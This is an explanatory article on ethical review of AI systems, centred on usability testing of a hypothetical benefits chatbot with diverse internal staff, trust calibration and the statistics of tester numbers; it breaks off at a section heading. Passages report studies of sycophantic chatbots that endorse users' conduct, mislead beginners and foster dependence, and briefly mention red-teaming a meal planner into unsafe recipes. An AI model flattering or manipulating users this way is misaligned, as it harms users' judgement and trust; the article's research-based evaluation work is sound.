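# Ethical review of AI systems across their lifecycle: testing with diverse internal users and acting on their feedback

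## What ethical review across an AI system's life involves

In an ethical review of an AI system, an organisation repeatedly checks whether the system could wrong or harm people and decides what to change or stop. Reviewers begin when the system is only an idea. They return to it as engineers design, train, test and release it, while it runs, whenever it changes, and when the organisation switches it off. Much of their evidence comes from documents and automated scores. Some organisations add user testing, where people use the system or a prototype so that the organisation can learn how they understand it and what goes wrong. Some start with a small group of their own staff.

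An internal tester is an employee who tries the system before outsiders can, whether or not testing is that person's job. A diverse group of testers is one the organisation has chosen for differences that could change how the system treats them, such as language, disability, age, gender, culture or technical skill. Demographic variety alone is not enough, since ten engineers from ten countries may all type the same clearly worded question. The testers look for negative outcomes, meaning any harm, exclusion, offence, false belief or misplaced trust that results from using the system or being subject to it. A chatbot can therefore cause a negative outcome without making a factual error, for instance by answering correctly in a language the customer reads poorly.

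The usual description of an AI system's lifecycle comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) lists planning and design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. These phases often repeat and need not follow in order. For example, a chatbot that already serves the public goes back to design when a benefit rule changes. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* groups much the same activities into three stages: discover, operate and retire. MIT's *AI Lifecycle Stages*, which used a language model to sort governance documents by stage, found that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and operation rather than at data collection. Reviewers who want to catch problems early therefore have less written guidance.

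### One chatbot from idea to retirement

Suppose the staff of a regional benefits service build a chatbot to tell customers who qualifies for food assistance, which changes to report, and what papers to send. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to generate text by training on vast amounts of it.

While the chatbot is still an idea, reviewers ask whether the service needs one and whose problem it would solve. Developers cannot yet use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring a system, because there is no system to score. But people who have been through the process of applying for benefits can already describe their experience. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) collected such accounts about SNAP, the main food-benefit programme in the United States. Participants described unclear instructions and caseworkers who interpreted the same policy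 differently, so that applicants could not predict how an office would treat their case. One participant wanted to know how Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, could affect SNAP. A team that had planned a chatbot for food benefits alone would learn from that remark that customers' questions also involve other programmes.

Ethical review at the design stage considers who the system might leave out. Rutgers reported a review of 56 SNAP websites in which only 11 had a chatbot, and only four of those supported Spanish. Developers can check which languages a chatbot supports without testers, but a Spanish-speaking tester might notice that its translated terms do not match those in the letters customers receive. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who leave such first-hand knowledge out of the early stages build their own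 assumptions into the product.

When reviewing data and training, reviewers check where the source documents and model answers came from, whose personal details they contain, and who labelled them. The best-documented real counterpart to the invented chatbot is GOV.UK Chat, which answers from published British government guidance. Its developers removed pages containing personal data so that the language model would never receive them, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Labelling is harder to check from documents alone. Gautam and colleagues warn that annotators may mislabel material about lives unlike their own. A tester who shares a flat with strangers might notice that the example answers treat everybody at one address as a single household.

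Benchmarks are strongest at the testing stage. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* consists of 459 SNAP questions, which policy experts sorted into seven phases of a case, starting before the application. The best model on its leaderboard scored about 77%. Such a score gives the service a fair idea of how often a model gets the rules wrong, and the phases help to locate the errors. But the questions are already put into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". Patients must first work out which parts of a muddled situation matter and how to express them, and benchmarks built from finished cases never test whether a model can help with that. A customer whose working hours fell in the month her sister moved in has the same problem if she does not know which of the two facts matters to the office. Most benchmarks also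 score only a single reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that this hides patterns that build up over a long exchange, such as repeated encouragement to depend on the system.

Organisations can test a system with people in several ways, and the method affects which problems they can find. Dogfooding is an organisation's everyday use of its own product before or alongside public release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes it as a long-standing informal way to discover bugs and usability problems. It suits an email program better than a benefits chatbot, because salaried staff seldom have a benefits question of their own and must make one up. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. In a field test, people use the system for ordinary purposes under realistic conditions.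 The US standards institute NIST (2025) ran both on the same kinds of chatbot. It told red teamers to get a meal planner to produce recipes with allergenic or otherwise prohibited ingredients, while field testers were to plan a meal around their own dietary needs and stop when they had what they wanted. In an A/B test, the organisation gives users one of two versions at random and compares their behaviour or ratings. The benefits service could use one to learn whether a warning above each answer makes customers check it.

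Before its public release, the chatbot should pass a release gate, a point beyond which a system may not go until named people have approved it. Software can do part of this review. Maiorano's gate, built for an internal marketing assistant, compares each new build with thresholds for task success, retained context, speed, safety and cited evidence, then returns a result of promote, hold or roll back. Engineers decide what to do with a held build. Human judgement matters most for a report that fits none of the measures, such as one from a tester who took a cautious answer to mean that she did not qualify. The organisation must also decide who approves the release. NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes the roles in AI development, recommends that the people who verify and validate a system be distinct from those who test it.

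Teams can release an AI system gradually. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat became available in the government's app on 26 March 2026 with no publicity, and that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks before the official launch on 14 May. This let the team watch ordinary use and check its safeguards before more people began using it.

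Once the system is in use, reviewers want to know what harm has appeared and who has stopped using it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot for caseworkers, the advisers who help people apply for benefits. Use tended to fall over time, which no benchmark could have revealed, however accurate the chatbot's answers were.

A new model or benefit rule can undo a repair that testers had confirmed, so after such a change it makes sense to have the same people retry the task they got stuck on. Automated checks also help. Over 38 evaluation runs, Maiorano's gate caught two builds bad enough to reject outright. When the chatbot is retired, the review covers who still relies on it and where they will go instead. Usage logs show how many customers remain, but not that some of them work nights and have no other time to ask.

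### Employees, customers and people who never use the system

Discussions of "users" tend to blur three groups together. Employees of the benefits service build the chatbot and may test it. Customers ask it questions. Other people never use it but are affected by the results, such as the children in a household that wrongly concludes it is ineligible, or an elderly woman whose son asks on her behalf. *Appendix A* makes the same distinction between end users, who interact with a system for a purpose, and affected individuals and communities, who do not necessarily interact with it. The OECD text counts people affected indirectly among a system's stakeholders.

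The distinction matters in practice because a test can only record the people who take part. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult SNAP questions. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw suggestions labelled as a chatbot's, which the researchers had written to be right or wrong. The researchers chose caseworkers partly because trained professionals can stop a bad answer before it reaches a client, but the caseworkers often failed to do so. On the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. The client would suffer from the wrong advice, but has no way of knowing that a chatbot contributed to it and would not appear in any test of the tool with its users.

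Employees are in some respects a poor substitute for customers, and choosing a diverse group of them only partly fixes this. They may differ in age, first language and disability, but they all work for the organisation, know its vocabulary and have probably heard that the product makes mistakes. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues for the lasting involvement of evaluators from outside the developer population. It cites the precedent of medicine, where mandates, funding and new venues, rather than goodwill, brought women into clinical trials in proper numbers. It is debatable whether a colleague from the payroll department counts as an outsider to the chatbot team, since she doesn't share the team's technical habits but does share its employer's interests.

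### What users believe, what they do, and what happens to them

A test can reveal what people believe about a system, how they use it, and how it affects them. These fail to match more often than one might expect.

Users' beliefs about a system are the easiest feedback to collect. In the early trials of GOV.UK Chat, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the government's name. A benchmark would have missed this because it tests the answers, not users' trust in their source. NIST's field testers filled in a questionnaire on whether the information was accurate, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip. NIST scored these perceptions separately from the labels that expert annotators gave the same kind of conversations. In its example results for the meal planner, the testers' answers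 produced a risk score of 2.03 out of 10, while the annotators' labels produced 3.56. For a television guide, the testers' score was higher, at 5.00 against 3.58. The two scores are based on different questions, so the gaps are only suggestive, but they are reason enough not to substitute one score for the other.

Testing a model alone doesn't show how well people will do with its help. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, caseworkers got only 65% of the hardest questions right even when every suggestion was correct. That was far above the 22% of colleagues without help, but far below what they would have scored by following the advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a wider gap among 1,298 people in Britain who worked through medical scenarios. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant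 condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than a control group that used whatever they liked, mostly internet search. The transcripts suggest some reasons for the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and people often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. When a language model played the patient instead, results improved and only weakly tracked those of real people. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind current ones, and newer systems may be better at drawing information out of people. The method of measuring people's answers as well as the model's still applies.

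Effects on the person are the hardest to see, partly because the person may welcome them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that the researchers had set either to endorse the user's conduct or not. Those who got the endorsing version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more, so a team that had asked only for satisfaction scores would have shipped the more harmful version. The experiment recorded intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone later apologised, so the final effect is still unknown. The delay is even longer for the benefits chatbot, where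 a customer may leave a test session content with an answer that loses her a payment two months later.

### What the evidence has to answer

Testing with a small, varied internal group raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether it finds harms that other checks miss, and the second is whether the findings change the release. Answering the first requires comparing the testers' findings with those from a benchmark, a red team or an outside pilot on the same system.

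GOV.UK Chat shows how difficult that comparison is. Its first three phases were internal and included red teaming by colleagues from across government, which exposed some exploits that the developers then guarded against. The developers next tested it with a dozen users, then invited 1,000. The misplaced trust in the government's name came to light among users. But the phases ran one after another on a changing system, with different instructions, and nobody set out to compare what each group would notice, so the result does not show that civil servants could not have found the problem.

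The record is clearer on acting on feedback than on testing with diverse internal users. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how data scientists turned the weaknesses exposed by early user testing into six evaluation criteria, including factual accuracy and strict reliance on official content. Later pilots drew more than 10,000 people. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some of them got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence, so the team had it ask clarifying questions. That change came from testing with members of the public, though, in numbers no internal group could match.

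*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a good case that current safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for declaring a deployed system safe. Its recommendations include qualitative research with affected communities, but it does not follow that a handful of employees can fill the gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* usefully separates efficient search for known kinds of failure, which automation does well, from the discovery of kinds of harm that nobody had listed. A small group of employees can't match the search of a machine that sends thousands of prompts overnight. Their contribution, if any, will probably be to notice problems that no one had thought to test for.

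## Observing a small group of people using the system

Watching a person use the system can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In a moderated usability test, a researcher gives one participant at a time a task and watches what happens. The method is inexpensive and much older than chatbots. GovStack's *Conduct Early Usability and Inclusive Testing*, guidance from an international project on digital public services, suggests testing with five to eight people, depending on how easily each person runs into a problem.

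Language models make these tests harder to interpret. The same question can produce a different answer an hour later, so a tester's confusion may come from the screen, the model or one unlucky reply. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, reviewed four of their own studies, two on voice assistants in cars and two on image generators for designers. They often could not tell which of these three causes explained a participant's trouble.

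### Choosing the people and the tasks

In its guide *Using moderated usability testing*, the British government asks teams to recruit actual or likely users. An organisation that starts with its own staff departs from this guidance, so it should at least look for the employees who most resemble its customers. For the benefits chatbot, that could mean a colleague who once claimed food assistance, one who reads English as a second language, one who uses a screen reader and one who has rarely used a chatbot.

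Participants' earlier experience with similar tools is easy to overlook. People who use chatbots every day already have a mental model, a working idea of how the system operates and what it will do next. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), an experiment with 48 people on an AI writing assistant, recruited people who said they understood such tools poorly, because experienced users would have brought fixed ideas with them. In one of the car studies, Park and colleagues had not asked about earlier experience, and they found that participants who were unsure what to do fell back on the commands they used with assistants at home. A team can't always recruit novices, but it can ask all participants about their experience and record the answers.

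Disabled testers should bring their own equipment where possible, because speech recognition software, for example, adapts to its user's voice. The British guide also advises researchers to learn how a screen reader works before they watch someone use one. Otherwise they may mistake a fault in the screen reader for one in the chatbot, or the reverse.

A good task sets a goal without hinting at how to reach it. "Find out whether you must report a change in household composition" gives the tester the official term, which is part of the answer. "Your brother moved in last week. Find out whether that affects your food benefits" leaves her to work out the term herself. The guide recommends tasks that draw on participants' own circumstances and documents, because people engage less with invented ones and uncover fewer contextual problems. This is awkward with employees, who may not want their employer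 to know that they have debts or claim a benefit. They should be free to play an invented character instead, and their managers should not see the recordings.

It also helps to let people choose their own tasks. In one car study, Park and colleagues let participants ask the assistant whatever they liked, and saw more spontaneous exploration than scripted tasks had produced. In another, they kept a few ideas ready for people who hesitated. For the benefits chatbot, the free task should probably come first, before testers learn from the set tasks what sort of question to ask.

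Because outputs vary, one exchange is weak evidence of how a system usually performs. When the Open Data Institute tested chatbots on questions about British government services, the answers were mostly accurate but varied widely in quality, with a long tail of bad ones. *Doing UX research in the AI space*, the internal rules of the software company GitLab, therefore calls for at least three similar tasks per participant. GitLab also has its researchers plant wrong answers in prototypes to see how people react. A benefits service that did this would have to correct each false answer before the tester left. After the session, an engineer can send the tester's exact words to the model another twenty times to see whether the reply she got was typical or rare.

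### Running the session

A session usually lasts 30 to 60 minutes. The moderator begins by explaining that the session is a test of the service, not the participant. Employees may need more reassurance on this than members of the public, since they may know the people who built the service.

The moderator then asks the participant to think aloud and say whatever goes through their mind as they work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used this method to study an AI fact-checker with five people aged 24 to 66, whose backgrounds ranged from physics to translation. Following a script, the researcher first asked how familiar each person was with AI and with fact-checking. The researcher then asked participants to describe their thoughts as they read the system's verdicts, including anything unclear or confusing, and warned them that they might sometimes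 be asked why they had done something.

Moderators should ask such questions sparingly. Home Office Digital's *Using cooperative usability testing with our expert users* (2022) warns that conversation during a task changes what people do, and notes that nobody sits next to them at work asking about the software. But some of the designers whom Park and colleagues observed blamed their own "bad writing" when the image generator misread a sketch, and mentioned this only when asked afterwards. The researchers recommend short questions after every task, such as what the participant expected the system to do and what they think it understood. GitLab advises against asking people whether they would use the product, because people predict their own behaviour badly.

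Colleagues who watch the session can take notes for the moderator. In *Usability testing*, 18F, a former digital team of the US government, has observers add to a shared log of issues during the session and discuss them straight afterwards. The software should also record prompts, replies and delays. Park and colleagues also suggest labelling events such as a wait of more than three seconds or a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. These labels help a team interpret its questionnaires. In one car study, participants' scores on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use, often reflected hallucinations and delays rather than the design of the interface, so a team that looked only at the scores might have redesigned the interface instead of addressing those problems.

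### Measuring what people believe

Testing of GOV.UK Chat revealed other false beliefs besides misplaced trust in the government's name. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users thought an answer could only be wrong if they had asked the question badly. Others thought they would spot any mistake themselves, and a general warning about errors does little for people who believe that.

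The team first put a short warning on the start page, then gave it a page of its own, but neither worked well enough. After more rounds of testing, it settled on a series of timed messages inside the chat, which explained that a model can state false information confidently and ended with a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the chatbot could be wrong, a much higher share than before. But the team had also changed how it asked the question, so the new messages may not explain the whole increase.

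A quiz makes it easier to measure a change in belief. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how flattering chatbots mislead beginners, participants rated their confidence in true and false statements about a debugging task before and after using the chatbot. The researchers counted a mental model as accurate if the participant was confident in the true statements and rejected the false ones. The benefits service could write statements such as "The chatbot can see my case file". It would do better to present them only after the session, because reading one beforehand may lead a tester to question something she would have taken for granted.

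Evaluators need to ask about trust separately from usability. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) reports that specialists who tried a chatbot for drawing diagrams of business processes gave it 67.2 out of 100 for usability, close to the usual benchmark of 68. Their trust in it averaged only 48.8%, well under the suggested threshold of 60%. They found it welcoming and easy to use but still did not rely on it. Whether a trust score is too high or too low depends on the tool's accuracy, and 48.8% may be about right if the tool is wrong half the time.

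In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's trust in language models' answers with the accuracy of those answers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and usually its explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

The first measure is calibration error. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands, took the difference between average confidence and the actual share of correct answers in each band, and averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If testers are 90% sure of ten answers and six are correct, the error for that band is 30 percentage points. The second measure is discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone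 who guesses scores 0.5, and someone who always gives correct answers the higher estimate scores 1. A tester can do well on only one of these measures. If she says "60%" for every answer and the system is right 60% of the time, her calibration is perfect, but her estimates don't help her decide which answers to check.

With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on discrimination, little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained some information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. Longer explanations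 raised it but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal probabilities by keeping only the estimates people made after seeing suitably worded explanations. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

These results probably overstate how much people overestimate chatbots in everyday use. The researchers picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of newer commercial models, found that they were still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. That study measured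 the models' confidence and not their users', so it is still unclear how far users' beliefs about the accuracy of current models are from the truth.

A small test can use the same method. Suppose five testers each estimate how likely each of three answers about food benefits is to be correct, and a policy expert then checks the answers. Fifteen estimates are too few to calculate a reliable calibration error, but they can reveal that a tester was 95% sure of a wrong answer, and the moderator can ask her why.

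How testers address a chatbot also shows what they think it is. They may apologise to it, call it "she" or expect it to remember last week's conversation. Politeness alone proves little, since many people are polite to machines, so the moderator should ask what the tester thinks the chatbot remembers or cares about. People who see a mind in the system do not necessarily trust its answers more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers showed people videos that presented language models as companions, tools or machines. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models, but viewers of the tool video trusted the models' outputs more, with an average rating of 4.77 against 4.31. Moderators therefore need to ask about personhood and trust separately.

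### From a remark to a changed product

In a hypothetical session with the benefits chatbot, the tester works in the service's mail room, speaks Polish at home and once claimed food assistance. For her free task, she types that her brother moved in last week and asks, "do I need to tell you?" The chatbot thanks her for letting it know, correctly explains when people who live together count as one household, and adds that she may have to report the change. She says, "Good, that's done then," apparently believing that she has just reported it.

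The moderator writes the sentence down and says nothing. After the task, he asks her what she thinks will happen next. She expects a letter with a new amount because she believes she has just reported the change. Every statement in the chatbot's answer was true, and it would have scored full marks on a benchmark.

An observer logs the finding with the tester's exact question, the reply, the model version, her remark and the belief behind it. An engineer resends her question twenty times, and fourteen of the replies open with thanks, so the misunderstanding did not come from an unusual reply.

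Next the team rates the severity of the problem. A widely used scale by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, which Princeton University's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout* adapts for students, is based on how often a problem occurs, how hard it is to overcome and whether it keeps troubling people once they know about it. The lowest rating, 0, means that the rater does not consider it a usability problem. After one session nobody knows how often customers would make this mistake. But the impact is serious, because a customer who wrongly thinks she has reported a change may receive too much money and have to pay it back. An ethical review should record possible harm separately from frequency, because a combined score can rank a rare but severe problem below a common, minor one. Raters often disagree, so it makes sense for two people to score a problem independently before they discuss it.

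A problem rated as severe may still go unfixed. *Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation*, which combined a field study with an experiment, found that other influences on designers can outweigh severity. The log should therefore give each finding a date, a space for the retest result, and an owner with the authority to change the product. Here the owner is the designer responsible for the chatbot's wording, who adds a line to the start page explaining that the chatbot can't see or change anyone's case. Three new testers try it, and one skips the line and makes the same mistake, much as GOV.UK Chat's users got past its early warnings.

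In her second version, the designer stops the chatbot from thanking people for information. When someone describes a change, the chatbot now begins by saying that the chat has not reported it and shows a button for the official form. The mail-room tester tries again and presses the button. This is encouraging, but she already knows about the trap, so her success doesn't show much about how a newcomer would fare, and the design has to be tried with new testers. The engineer also adds twenty versions of the mail-room tester's original question to the automated checks, in case a later model returns to the old phrasing.

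*Using the RITE method to improve products* (Medlock, Wixon and colleagues, 2002) describes a case of such rapid repair, on the tutorial for Age of Empires II, a 1999 strategy game. The team watched 16 people who had never played a game of this type and changed the tutorial between participants whenever both the cause of a problem and its solution seemed obvious. When the cause was unclear, it watched more people first. It found 31 problems and fixed 30, but six of the fixes did not work at first and had to be redone. In one of these cases, players thought they had to turn villagers into soldiers, and the team blamed the game's inconsistent use of "train" and "create" for the same action. It changed the wording to "train" throughout, but the next player made the same mistake. The problem disappeared when the team used "create" instead. If the team had stopped testing after its first fix,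 the problem would have remained in the released game.

After the last change, six more people played without running into any of the repaired problems. A fault that affects 30% of players would have had an 88% chance of reappearing in a group of six, but one that affects 10% would have had only a 47% chance. Medlock and colleagues also credit their success to the developers who attended the sessions and could change the game within hours. A benefits service that needs legal approval for every sentence will take longer to make changes.

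GitLab's *Rapid Iterative Testing and Evaluation (RITE)* describes a process in which researchers test with three participants, fix any problems they find and repeat with three new participants. Once a group of three has no trouble, the researchers add two more people, and they stop testing when all five have finished without a problem. For its AI features, GitLab halts a task as soon as two people have failed it, so that other participants don't spend an hour on a known fault.

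### Where observation falls short

Skilled observers miss things that lie outside their own experience. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed 168 pieces of design advice into 18 guidelines, such as making clear how often a system may be wrong. To validate the guidelines, they asked 49 design practitioners, recruited through mailing lists at a large software company, to look for examples in 20 popular products. The practitioners made 785 judgements. They judged that a product followed a guideline in 313 cases and broke one in 277. They were neutral in 89 cases and thought the guideline did not apply in 106. Microsoft still offers designers the same 18 guidelines, now with a workbook and a library of examples.

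The practitioners struggled most with the guidelines on social norms and bias. One saw no social bias in a voice assistant, while another pointed out that its default female voice fitted the stereotype of a secretary. One judged a navigation app free of bias unless users were "biased against fastest route". Another, looking at the same type of product, noticed that it offered no way to set a slower walking speed, as if everyone were healthy. Amershi and colleagues concluded that a diverse set of evaluators may be necessary. Their study makes this plausible but did not test it, since they did not compare a diverse group with a uniform one.

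A small test also doesn't show how common a problem is. If two of six testers misread an answer, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all customers who would misread it is about 4% to 78%. Even that range assumes that the six were a random sample of customers, which employees are not. The Government Digital Service dealt with this in its web pilot by combining methods. It analysed the paths of 4,764 visits and scored 1,084 questions and answers to measure how often things went wrong. To understand why, it also ran 99 remote tests with five timed tasks each and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week.

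An hour-long session is also too short to observe effects that build up over weeks, such as growing dependence. Some practitioners in Amershi and colleagues' study complained that they could not judge in one sitting whether a product adapted cautiously to its user.

Finally, people behave differently when someone is watching. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 192 German-speaking users described how they handle false answers. They often checked outputs that mattered to them personally or professionally, but usually accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. A tester sitting beside a moderator has a reason to look careful, especially if the moderator is a colleague, and may click on a source link that she would ignore if she were alone. Diaries get closer to ordinary use, although the people keeping them still know that somebody will read them.

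## How many testers it takes to find a problem

Observed sessions take time, so a team has to decide how many to hold. The usual answer is five, which comes from a simple formula and an average from studies done around 1990. The formula is sound, but the average often doesn't fit the system a team is testing.

### The formula and the origin of "five users"

The discovery probability, p, is the chance that one tester encounters a given problem, recognises it and reports it. In a moderated session, an observer can recognise and report the problem instead, as happened with the mail-room tester.

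One tester misses the problem with probability 1 − p. If testers are independent, so that one person's result doesn't change another's chances, these probabilities multiply. Two testers both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and n testers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one of them finds it, so the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chances for groups of five, ten and twenty are:

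| Discovery probability p | 5 testers | 10 testers | 20 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The five-user rule comes from the study in the top row. Robert Virzi, a researcher at GTE Laboratories, tested an electronic calendar with 20 undergraduates and found 40 problems, then tested a voicemail system with 12 people and found 13. He then drew small random groups from these participants. As Fox (2015) recounts in *The Science of Usability Testing*, groups of four or five found, on average, about 80% of the problems that the full group found.

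Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to 11 studies, including Virzi's calendar test. The average p was 0.31, which means five testers find about 84% of the problems (1 − 0.69⁵). But only five of the studies tested users. In the other six, evaluators inspected an interface themselves, and their skill made a large difference. For one telephone banking system, p was 0.21 among non-specialists and 0.58 among experts in both usability and that type of interface. At the low end, a user test of an office software suite had a p of only 0.12, which means five testers find 47% of the problems and it takes 15 to reach 85%.

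Nielsen and Landauer weighed the cost of each extra tester against the value of the problems that person would probably find, and put the best number at seven for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) relied on the figure for small projects when it tested a conversational product adviser with seven people, who rated it favourably but revealed seven problems. The 1993 calculation behind that figure assumed that an extra tester costs $1,000 and that finding a problem is worth $1,000. An ethical review can't simply use those values, because a missed problem may cause a customer to lose a month of food benefits.

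The slogan comes from Nielsen's *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000). He advised splitting a budget for 15 testers into three rounds of five, with repairs between rounds. He warned that the formula holds only for comparable users who will use the product in similar ways.

The advice that teams receive now largely omits these conditions. *Developing and Applying a Usability Testing Methodology for a Website* (2026), a tutorial on testing with stroke survivors and their carers, still teaches that four or five users uncover about 80% of problems in less formal tests, and that the most severe problems consistently appear in this small sample. Virzi's results supported the claim about severe problems, but James Lewis, who had tested the office suite, found no link between a problem's severity and how readily a small sample reveals it. Ethical reviewers have particular reason to doubt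 the claim, since a severe harm may depend on an unusual household or a rare combination of benefits.

### What happened when researchers checked the rule

Jared Spool and Will Schroeder published an early challenge in 2001, which Fox also describes. They tested websites that sold music and videos and recorded 378 problems. On one site, the first five participants found only 35% of the problems, and new problems kept appearing through all 18 sessions.

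Two years later, Faulkner (2003) ran a larger test, reported in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, with 60 people using a weekly time-sheet system. She then drew random groups of five from the 60 and calculated what share of the problems each group had found. Over 100 draws the average was 85%, almost exactly as the rule predicts. But some groups found 99% and another only 55%, and a team that runs a single test can't tell what share its own group has found.

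Faulkner's worst group of ten testers found 80% of the problems, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. The average rose much less, from 95% with ten testers to 97% with fifteen, according to Human Factors International, a usability consultancy. Beyond ten testers, then, adding people mainly reduced the risk of getting a group that missed many problems.

Even these figures are probably too high. Faulkner could count only the problems that at least one of her 60 participants revealed, so the true shares are lower if the participants missed any. People can also go wrong in only a limited number of ways on a time sheet, whereas they can type any sentence into a chatbot.

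### Why an average misleads

Suppose a chatbot has 100 problems. Fifty are easy to find, with a p of 0.6, and fifty are hard, with a p of 0.02. The average is 0.31, the same as Nielsen and Landauer's, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 84 problems. But they will find about 99% of the easy ones (1 − 0.4⁵) and only 10% of the hard ones (1 − 0.98⁵), or 54 in all. Five more testers would raise the total only to 59, and finding 85% of the hard problems would take 94 testers.

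The team would have trouble noticing the shortfall, because it can estimate p only from the problems on its list, and most of those are easy to find. In this example, an average tester finds 31 of the 54 listed problems, so the team would estimate p at 0.57. Using that estimate in the formula, it would conclude that it had found more than 98% of all the problems. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* therefore advises teams to read the 85% as a share of the more obvious problems, those that affect more than about a third of users.

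One correction, the Good–Turing adjustment, is a statistical method that estimates how many problems a test missed from the number that only one tester found. If there are many of these, others probably remain unseen. In its simplest form, the adjustment assumes that there are as many unseen problems as problems found by exactly one tester. In Nielsen and Landauer's office suite example, fifteen testers found 145 problems, 76 of which came up with only one person. The original formula gives a total of 166 problems, which means the test found 87% of them. The adjustment raises the total to 221 and lowers the share found to 66%.

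Researchers still use versions of this method. *Measuring FVIII Activity and Thrombin Generation Simultaneously* (2025), which included a usability study of a blood-clotting test device, used an adjusted p of 0.238 and estimated that its seven participants would reveal 85% of use errors. But those participants had different roles, and lowering the average p still assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Later models let p vary from problem to problem, but with only a few sessions their estimates are too uncertain to use for planning. A team can at least check how many testers found each problem on its own list. If most were found by only one tester, the next tester will probably find more.

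### Recruiting people who can meet the problem

The discovery probability also varies between people. Suppose that only 5% of customers can encounter a problem, perhaps because it affects one make of screen reader, and that p is 0.2 for each of them. For a randomly chosen tester, p is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, so ten random testers find the problem about 10% of the time. In 60% of such groups, nobody could have encountered it.

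If the team instead recruits five of its ten testers from the affected group, the chance of discovery rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A randomly recruited group would need 111 people to have the same chance. This is a good mathematical argument for a diverse group when a problem is confined to a minority.

The gain depends on recruiting testers from the minority who meet the problem. Five testers recruited for their age will not help with the screen-reader problem unless some of them use that screen reader. The calculation also assumes that some people meet or notice problems that others miss, which only experiments can establish. In addition, p may be lower for employees than for customers in the same group, because a colleague who has used a screen reader at work for ten years may work around a fault without thinking about it. If that lowers p from 0.2 to 0.05, five such colleagues have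 only a 23% chance of finding the problem.

Ten testers also can't include five people from each of four groups unless some belong to more than one. Nielsen suggested three or four people from each group when there are two groups, and three from each when there are more, reasoning that many problems are common to everyone. That is reasonable for the common problems, but three testers would find the screen-reader problem only 49% of the time. Fox recommends five to ten people per user group, and more if the group is diverse. She adds that US government agencies need clearance from the Office of Management and Budget to test with ten or more participants, so some stop at nine even when a larger sample would help.

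### What a clean test says about rare harms

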